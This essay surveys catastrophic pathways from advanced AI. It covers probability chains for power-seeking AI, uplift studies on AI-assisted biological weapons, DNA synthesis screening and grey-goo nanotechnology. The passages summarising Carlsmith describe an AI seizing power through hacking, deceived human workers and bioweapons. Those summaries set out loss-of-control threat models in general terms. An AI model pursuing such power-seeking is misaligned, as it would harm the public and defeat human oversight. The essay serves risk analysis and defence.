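# Catastrophic pathways from advanced AI, and how fiction and media imagery shape which ones people fear

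## What counts as a catastrophe, and how a pathway to one is judged

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause, or help people to cause, harm on a scale that few events in history have reached. The routes researchers discuss include engineered pathogens, attacks on power and water systems, nuclear escalation, autonomous weapons, and the seizure or slow loss of human power over governments and economies. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review, that many other research leaders think extinction from AI highly unlikely. Films, news pictures and headlines also show AI catastrophes, but the ones that make a good picture are not necessarily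 the likely ones. Judging which are likely requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or comparable damage to society. Extinction is the death of every human being.

Writers set different minimum thresholds for a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million lives or 10 trillion dollars, and another of 10% of the world's population. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use a figure of about 10% of humanity, but they count everyone affected, not only those killed, and assume that the world can eventually recover. Legislators have set far lower thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a bill on the developers of the most capable AI models, a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1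 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). The bill also requires that the harm arise from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over years.

"Existential risk" causes more confusion because its definitions differ. A 2022 definition by Congress, now in the U.S. Code, limits the term to human extinction. Most researchers use it more broadly, for any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. A probability of "existential catastrophe" can therefore include futures in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

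A nuclear war could be a catastrophe without causing human extinction. In the worst scenarios, smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one modelling team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States; another team expects less soot and milder effects. Either outcome would be a catastrophe, but even 5 billion deaths would leave some 3 billion people alive. Extinction would require virtually everyone to die, in every kind of environment that people inhabit, and the few survivors to be unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with later threats. A larger arsenal would do little to make extinction more likely, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach.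 According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that extinction was implausible in the scenarios they studied unless someone set out to achieve it.

### Source and means

The source of a harm is whoever or whatever starts it. The means is what physically does the damage, such as a virus, a power failure or a drone. Three sources come up often in discussions of AI. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to cause harm. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot correct. An accident is harm that no human or machine intended.

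A single source of catastrophe can act through many means. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a philosophical analysis of loss of control, lists what a power-seeking AI system might use: hacking, stolen or earned money, automated factories and laboratories, paid or deceived human workers, and political influence. For destruction, Carlsmith adds biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, and attacks on food, water and energy. He also notes that such a system might rely mostly on peaceful means, by selling useful goods and services. The system could harm people without hating them, simply because they were in its way.

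The same means of harm can also have several sources. An engineered virus might come from a terrorist with an AI assistant, an AI system acting on its own, or a laboratory accident in AI-assisted research. Better vaccines help against the virus whatever its source, while better control of AI systems removes one source of many different weapons but does nothing about the terrorist.

Films usually merge the source of a catastrophe with its means. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides to destroy humanity, but audiences remember the humanoid robot it sends, so the robot comes to stand for both the decision and the weapon. Lawmakers' lists can mix the two as well. SB 53 lists a means (help with making a weapon of mass destruction) alongside a source (an AI model evading its developer's control). An escaped model that helped someone build such a weapon would fall under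 both.

Some dangers have no clear source. Companies and governments could hand more and more work to AI until people no longer control their own economies, without anyone intending this or any system disobeying. Grey and Segerie classify such cases separately, as systemic risks. They treat accidents, along with commercial competition and corporate indifference, as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. They concede that most real cases will mix several causes.

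### Hazard, event and consequence

A pathway is the chain of steps that leads from an AI system's abilities to a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) mapped such chains for AI far more intelligent than humans using a fault tree, a tool engineers have long used for other dangerous technologies. A fault tree places the disaster at the top and branches downward into the events that could combine to produce it. Each joint shows whether all the events below it must happen ("and") or any one is enough ("or"). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes working in the other direction, from an AI system's abilities to the harms they could cause.

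*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each pathway into three parts. The hazard is a potential source of harm, often an ability that also has good uses. The event turns that potential into an incident, and the consequence is the resulting harm. The paper applies this scheme to six types of risk, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

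| Type of risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Model with CBRN abilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model able to mount cyberattacks | A cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, broken supply chains, conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
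| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

Chin then describes each type along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone meant the harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeded at something bad or failed at something good;
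- entity: whether a human, an AI or both acted;
- polarity: whether one agent or many interacting agents caused the harm;
- linearity: whether the steps run straight or feed back on each other;
- reach: whether the harm falls on outsiders;
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a reaction to an earlier one.

CBRN risk is classified as intentional, competent, human-led and linear, while geopolitical risk is unintentional, non-linear and indirect. These differences help in choosing safeguards, since checking customers' identities can hinder a deliberate attacker but doesn't make two governments less afraid of each other's progress.

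Some of Chin's labels are doubtful. He classes the reach of CBRN risk as internal, meaning the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, his discussion contradicts his summary table on two of the seven dimensions. He acknowledges the larger limits, including that each pathway illustrates a single scenario and that he assigns no probabilities. The row on sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction because, he observes, people who warn of that danger seldom describe the physical steps.

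### The arithmetic of chains

A route leads to catastrophe only if every step on it happens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Each of these has to be conditional, that is, judged on the assumption that all the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

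Several unlikely routes to catastrophe can add up to a considerable danger. In an invented example, a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have occurred. The chance of the whole route is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, which is about 3%. If there are six such routes and they are independent, meaning that whether one occurs doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance that none occurs is (31/32)⁶, or about 83%. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 17%.

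The chance that at least one of the six routes succeeds is lower if they all depend on the same AI system. Suppose all six share their first two steps: someone builds an AI system with harmful goals, and it escapes correction. Each route still has a 3% chance on its own. But in three cases out of four the shared steps fail and all six routes fail together, so the chance of at least one success drops from 17% to about 14%. If they shared their first four steps, it would be about 6%.

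Once the two common steps have happened, the chance that at least one of the six routes succeeds rises to about 55%. A capable system could also choose the most promising route, try another after a failure, or combine them, and figures worked out for each route alone don't account for this. The best place to intervene is therefore before the routes divide, because stopping the process there blocks all of them.

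Carlsmith's analysis contains a real chain of this kind. He asks about the years up to 2070 and gives six steps, each conditional on those before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
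4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high figures for the same steps, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. The fifth step uses a single estimate of 40% to cover all physical means, including pathogens, drones and hacked power grids.

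Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), a blog post written in reply, quotes his three objections. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same point. They are also reluctant to assign high probabilities, so each added step lowers the product too much. For example, if each of the five 50% steps above is split into two, each half-step must get about 71% to leave the total unchanged. A cautious forecaster who has learned nothing new but gives each half-step 60% ends up with 0.6% for the whole route, a fifth of the original figure.

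Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. An excerpt in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) shows that Silver reached this figure by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. But a candidate's survival through four stages is evidence about the voters, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than 50%. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver later said his team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model, partly because the modern nomination process goes back only to 1972. In a passage quoted on MetaFilter under the heading *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said he thought 10 or 15% would have been appropriate.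 One surprising result cannot refute a 2% forecast, but the diagnosis of how he arrived at it is sound.

Kaufman still defends multiplying the steps. Businesses routinely do this to estimate how many people who start a process will finish it, and he thinks it works much better than guessing the total. But the comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are, because a business can count its customers at every step and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Carlsmith accepts that these biases may affect his own six-step estimate, which he calls a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He adds that reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much must be true for its conclusion to hold.

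Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, just as listing many steps in one route can shrink it. Twenty independent routes at 3% each give about a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. People also tend to judge a detailed story likelier than a bare one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Because there is no track record to check the estimates against, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a route is most useful for finding which step accounts for the disagreement.

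### Five tests for a route

Five questions make it possible to compare routes as different as a virus and a stolen election.

1. How far does the harm spread? Some harms stay where they begin, and others travel by infection, by network or by famine. Catastrophe can stop at one region's borders. Extinction has to reach remote islands, submarines and research stations.

2. How fast does it move? What counts is the time between the first visible sign and the point at which nobody can stop the damage. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that harmful but containable failures would come first, followed by product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If AI abilities grow very quickly, there is less time for any of this. A slow route can still be dangerous when, as with Chin's environmental risk, no single event ever raises the alarm.

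3. How many willing or deceived people does it need? An AI system without hands must pay, persuade, trick or threaten someone who has them, unless it controls machines that can do the work. Each helper may refuse, blunder or go to the police. As factories and laboratories become more automated, the number falls.

4. What defences and means of recovery exist? A defence breaks the chain at some step, and recovery limits the harm once the chain is complete. Both have to be judged as they will stand when the attack comes. Carlsmith makes this point about hacking, where an AI system's skill matters only in relation to the security of its own time. For Grey and Segerie, the possibility of recovery is what separates a catastrophe from an existential one.

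5. How good is the evidence? Past events and controlled trials count for most, then simulations, then expert opinion, with invented scenarios last. Even a real precedent may be small or remote. Chin's precedent for biological attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and for sudden loss of control he turns to the 1973 military coup in Chile, in which no machine took part. The anthrax case proves that one skilled person can make and send a biological weapon, but it is weak evidence about a million deaths. For extinction the evidence is thinner still, since every candidate cause is either very rare in the historical record or, as ÓhÉigeartaigh says, entirely without precedent.

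## Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe, such as a virus or bacterium, whose genes people have altered or assembled. Researchers worry that AI might help people who want to start an epidemic but lack the skill, and that it might help skilled people make a pathogen worse than any in nature.

### The arithmetic of contagion

A bomb harms the people near it, and two bombs harm about twice as many. A contagious pathogen multiplies inside its victims, who pass it on to people the attacker never came near. Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If an outbreak starts with one case and R stays the same, then:

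new cases in generation n = Rⁿ

If each case causes 2.5 new infections, the fifth generation has about 98 cases and the tenth about 9,500, bringing the total to about 15,900. At five days per generation, ten generations take fifty days. The threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths, which would require 100 million infections if 1% of infected people die. Unchecked growth would reach that number at about the twentieth generation, after a little over three months.

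The size of the first release matters much less for a contagious pathogen than for other weapons. An attacker who initially infected 100 people instead of one would put the outbreak only five generations of transmission, or 25 days, ahead.

Growth never stays unchecked for that long. People who recover are often immune, at least for a time, others stay at home, and governments trace contacts or close schools. All of this lowers R, the average number of new infections per case, and modest reductions have large effects. Halving R from 2.5 to 1.25 cuts the tenth generation from about 9,500 cases to about 9. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out.

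Contagion also makes a pathogen a poor weapon for most purposes, because an attacker can't aim it or call it back. A government that released one would endanger its own population. The people most likely to want such a weapon are therefore those who want to kill indiscriminately or don't mind doing so.

### From intent to spread

An attack has to pass through several stages, and AI could help with some of them much more than others.

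| Stage | What AI could ease | What stays physical or human |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little | A motive for mass killing |
| Planning | Finding and explaining published knowledge | Judging which advice to trust |
| Design | Proposing new genetic sequences | Testing whether a design works in living things |
| Acquisition | Little | Materials, equipment, premises, suppliers' checks |
| Production | Diagnosing failed experiments | Hands, time, safe handling |
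| Release | Planning | Someone or something on the spot |
| Spread | Almost nothing | Biology, people's behaviour, the public-health response |

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are mostly relevant to planning and production. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. But a protocol is only a set of instructions, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in the article that getting from genetic material to a working virus is not simple. The article also describes working out why an experiment failed as an essential skill that textbooks can't teach.

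Specialised models called biological design tools are relevant to the design stage. Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, announced in August that generative AI had helped write complete, functional genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The researchers still had to build and test the viruses in a laboratory.

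An AI system pursuing a goal of its own would face the same physical stages as a human attacker.

### Tests of knowledge

The first studies of uplift, the extra chance of success that AI help gives, tested planning on paper. In RAND's red-team study, published in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack as an exercise, some with a chatbot and the web and others with the web alone. The researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial of this design with 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

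Those models are now several generations old. By 2025, a controlled trial in the same table showed scores 1.70 times as high with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4. A separate Anthropic trial in a physical laboratory, with only eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about the same as teams of top virologists. Biology novices using LLMs scored 28%.

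The experts' average of 22% on this test shows that the questions are hard and specialised, so a score of 60% does not make a model almost three times as good a virologist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images, so a text-only score covers only the other 107. According to the report, the test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Question-and-answer tests do not show whether a person could follow a model's advice for weeks, with real equipment, and notice when the advice is wrong.

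*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were adding errors or failing to ask for what the models could provide.

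### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions with no teacher. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the researchers assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

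| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result shows no sign that AI helped novices complete the work. But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, which was far fewer than the researchers expected and too few to rule out a useful effect. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

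Hong and colleagues therefore decided, after seeing the data, to pool the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. They estimated that LLM access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, access could slightly lower the chance of success but more likely raises it modestly, and an effect like the fourfold gain on computer-based tasks is improbable.

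Participants with LLMs were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and participants who used the LLMs more were not detectably more successful at growing cells.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project. But a determined person could also take longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better, and use newer ones. The trial is the best available measurement of how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but it does not set an upper limit on how much current models could help someone with training.

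### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists doubt that a lack of advice holds back would-be attackers. They point instead to tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. A lone scientist making a virus, like the villain of Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, would need a lot of it.

Two historical cases support this objection. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work. It tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It did kill people with nerve gas, a chemical weapon, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

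The second case is the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is right, the attacker had access to a government laboratory and the skill that comes from long experience, whereas Aum wanted to kill large numbers of people but was not skilled enough. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the letters did not start a chain of infections, and the toll stopped at five deaths.

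Such cases are rare, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes to how seldom people with the motive have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that widely available AI will remove this barrier by lending its intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, running a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and argue that the simplest paths to misuse require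 only the basic skills.

The laboratory trial partly supports them. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on hands-on teaching, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without any. Very few people in either group completed the core sequence, though, even in a laboratory already equipped for them. An attacker working in secret also lacks the teachers and colleagues whom students and amateurs can normally ask for help.

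In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found another cause of failure. One task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the LLM group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count.

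Better models would help little if most of the failures had come from poor laboratory technique, but they should help more if wrong advice caused many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They concede that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is an upper limit, and it applies to only one task.

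Aum's failure can be read in a similar way. Some of its mistakes came from ignorance, and a competent adviser could have caught them, but better advice would not have fixed its poor discipline or made its equipment work. On the present evidence, the need for tacit knowledge slows novices down a great deal and stops most of them. Whether that continues depends largely on how reliable a model's advice is for someone who cannot check it, which can be measured only by repeating the trial with newer models.

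### Where developers draw the line

AI companies make decisions before such evidence arrives. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. These precautions can be reasonable despite the trial's weak result, because being unable to rule out a risk requires much less evidence than demonstrating it.

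Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons. CB-2 covers the ability to stand in for the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy new ones. In *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

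Anthropic judged later models similarly. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. It also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of that conclusion, objects that the public evidence depends on evaluations that require much human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

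OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is called High. A model reaches this level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the level in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. A higher level, Critical, covers helping experts create dangerous new threats.

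All these judgements come from companies assessing their own products, but there is also some evidence about real use. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five worrying uses of Claude in biology (discussed in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users were scientists, and a trial on novices cannot measure how much AI would help people like them.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters of the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If these annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance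 of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition for the fivefold increase had already been met.

A second survey hints that people assign a high risk to a test result while it is hypothetical and discount it once models achieve it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results of the laboratory trial were out. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though models had by then passed the virology test. The panel and the definition differed somewhat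 from those of the first survey, so the comparison is loose.

The same panel expected the AI models to help far more than they did in the trial. Its median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%.

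GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rise of ten percentage points, which is well above anything Hong and colleagues observed on the core tasks.

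*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reviews a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters, in which both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. The forecasters answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Defences and their gaps

The institute's forecasters thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. One was keeping the most capable models proprietary and protecting them against prompts designed to bypass their restrictions. The other was legally requiring companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen both their customers and their orders.

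This second measure, called synthesis screening, takes place when a digital design is about to become a physical object, so it helps whether the design came from a textbook, a chatbot or an AI system acting alone. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, after scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically. In 2024 the White House required federally funded life sciences researchers to use suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

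The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, who have to verify customers, screen orders and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, whereas the earlier rules relied on suppliers' own assurances. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

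The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a later administration could change the rules. Bills before both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026), as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

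Deciding which sequences count as dangerous is a harder technical problem. Older screening checks whether a sequence resembles one on a list, but AI design tools may produce sequences that do the same harm without looking alike. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) described an American standard that shifts screening from resemblance to function, and complained in October that the promised guidance on applying it had not appeared. One country's rules also don't bind suppliers elsewhere. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could still spread in practice, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

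If prevention fails, early detection matters because cases multiply quickly. In the earlier example, the fifth generation of infection brings about 100 new cases and the tenth almost 10,000. Early detection depends on surveillance, the routine testing of patients, wastewater and other samples for unusual disease. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing American monitoring systems failed, and call for systems that run continuously.

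Vaccines can end an epidemic, but they come late. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, extraordinarily fast by earlier standards. If each generation of infections takes five days, eleven months is more than 60 generations, so other measures have to hold R down in the meantime. With R at 2.5, at least 60% of people must be immune before each case leads to fewer than one more, and that assumes the vaccine blocks infection completely. AI could shorten the wait. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

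## Self-replicating nanotechnology

Self-replicating nanotechnology would consist of machines smaller than a living cell that build copies of themselves from the material around them. Nobody has made such a machine. A tiny release could multiply into an enormous population, as with a contagious pathogen, but the machines wouldn't need to infect a host. In the worst imagined case, they would consume every living thing on Earth. Writers on AI risk have long used this technology as an example of how a superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

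### Molecular manufacturing

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule and pressing it against the right spot on a workpiece, a technique researchers now call mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle quote his description of the assembler, the device that would do this, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). It is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, and a molecular tape, read like a punched paper tape, controls its movements. If the tape holds the assembler's own plans, and the machine has energy and materials, it can copy itself.

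Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, describes a factory in which tiny devices fixed in place make small blocks, larger devices join these into bigger blocks, and so on. Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's calculation that if every part of a car consisted of a thousand smaller parts, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from its molecules. The favoured material is diamondoid (stiff carbon structures similar to diamond). The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that tried to develop such a factory, writes on its page *What is a Nanofactory?* that one might fit on a desk and run on electricity and a simple gas such as propane or acetylene.

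Drexler hoped nanotechnology would bring cheap, clean production and better medicine, but he also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as grey goo.

### What the doubling example leaves out

Drexler illustrated replication with a machine of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms per second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. If every copy does the same, the number of machines after t seconds is:

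N = 2^(t/1,000)

At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine becomes about 69 billion in ten hours. If their atoms are mostly carbon, together they weigh little more than a milligram. But their combined weight reaches a tonne after about 18 hours, and after about 29 hours it equals that of all the carbon in living things.

Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, where growth would stop when the chemicals ran out. Retellings could easily omit this limit. For example, the home-computer magazine Compute! (1987) said that replicators would build their offspring "using air or mud".

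Freitas (2000) made the first detailed estimate of what would limit replicators outside containment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment.

Raw material is one limit on replication. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, so carbon-based replicators would have to get their material mainly from living things. They would also need scarcer elements such as sulphur, which makes up as much as 8% of published designs but only 0.2% of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might avoid this.

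Energy is a harder constraint to design around. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of diamondoid would give off about 100 megajoules of heat. Burning enough living matter to supply a kilogram of carbon would release only about 80 megajoules, assuming it burns like wood. Freitas therefore doubts that replicators could convert all of that matter using chemical energy alone.

Errors also matter, because each copy must work well enough to make further copies. Suppose a machine takes a billion steps to build and any mistake ruins it. At an average of one error per billion steps, about 37% of copies work, but at ten errors, fewer than one in 20,000 do. Real designs could tolerate or correct some mistakes, but Freitas and Merkle still expect the error rate to limit how large an assembler can become. Faster machines make more errors because they run hotter. In one example from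 Freitas, a tiny force sensor has a 0.2% chance of misreading at room temperature and a 3% chance at about 230°C.

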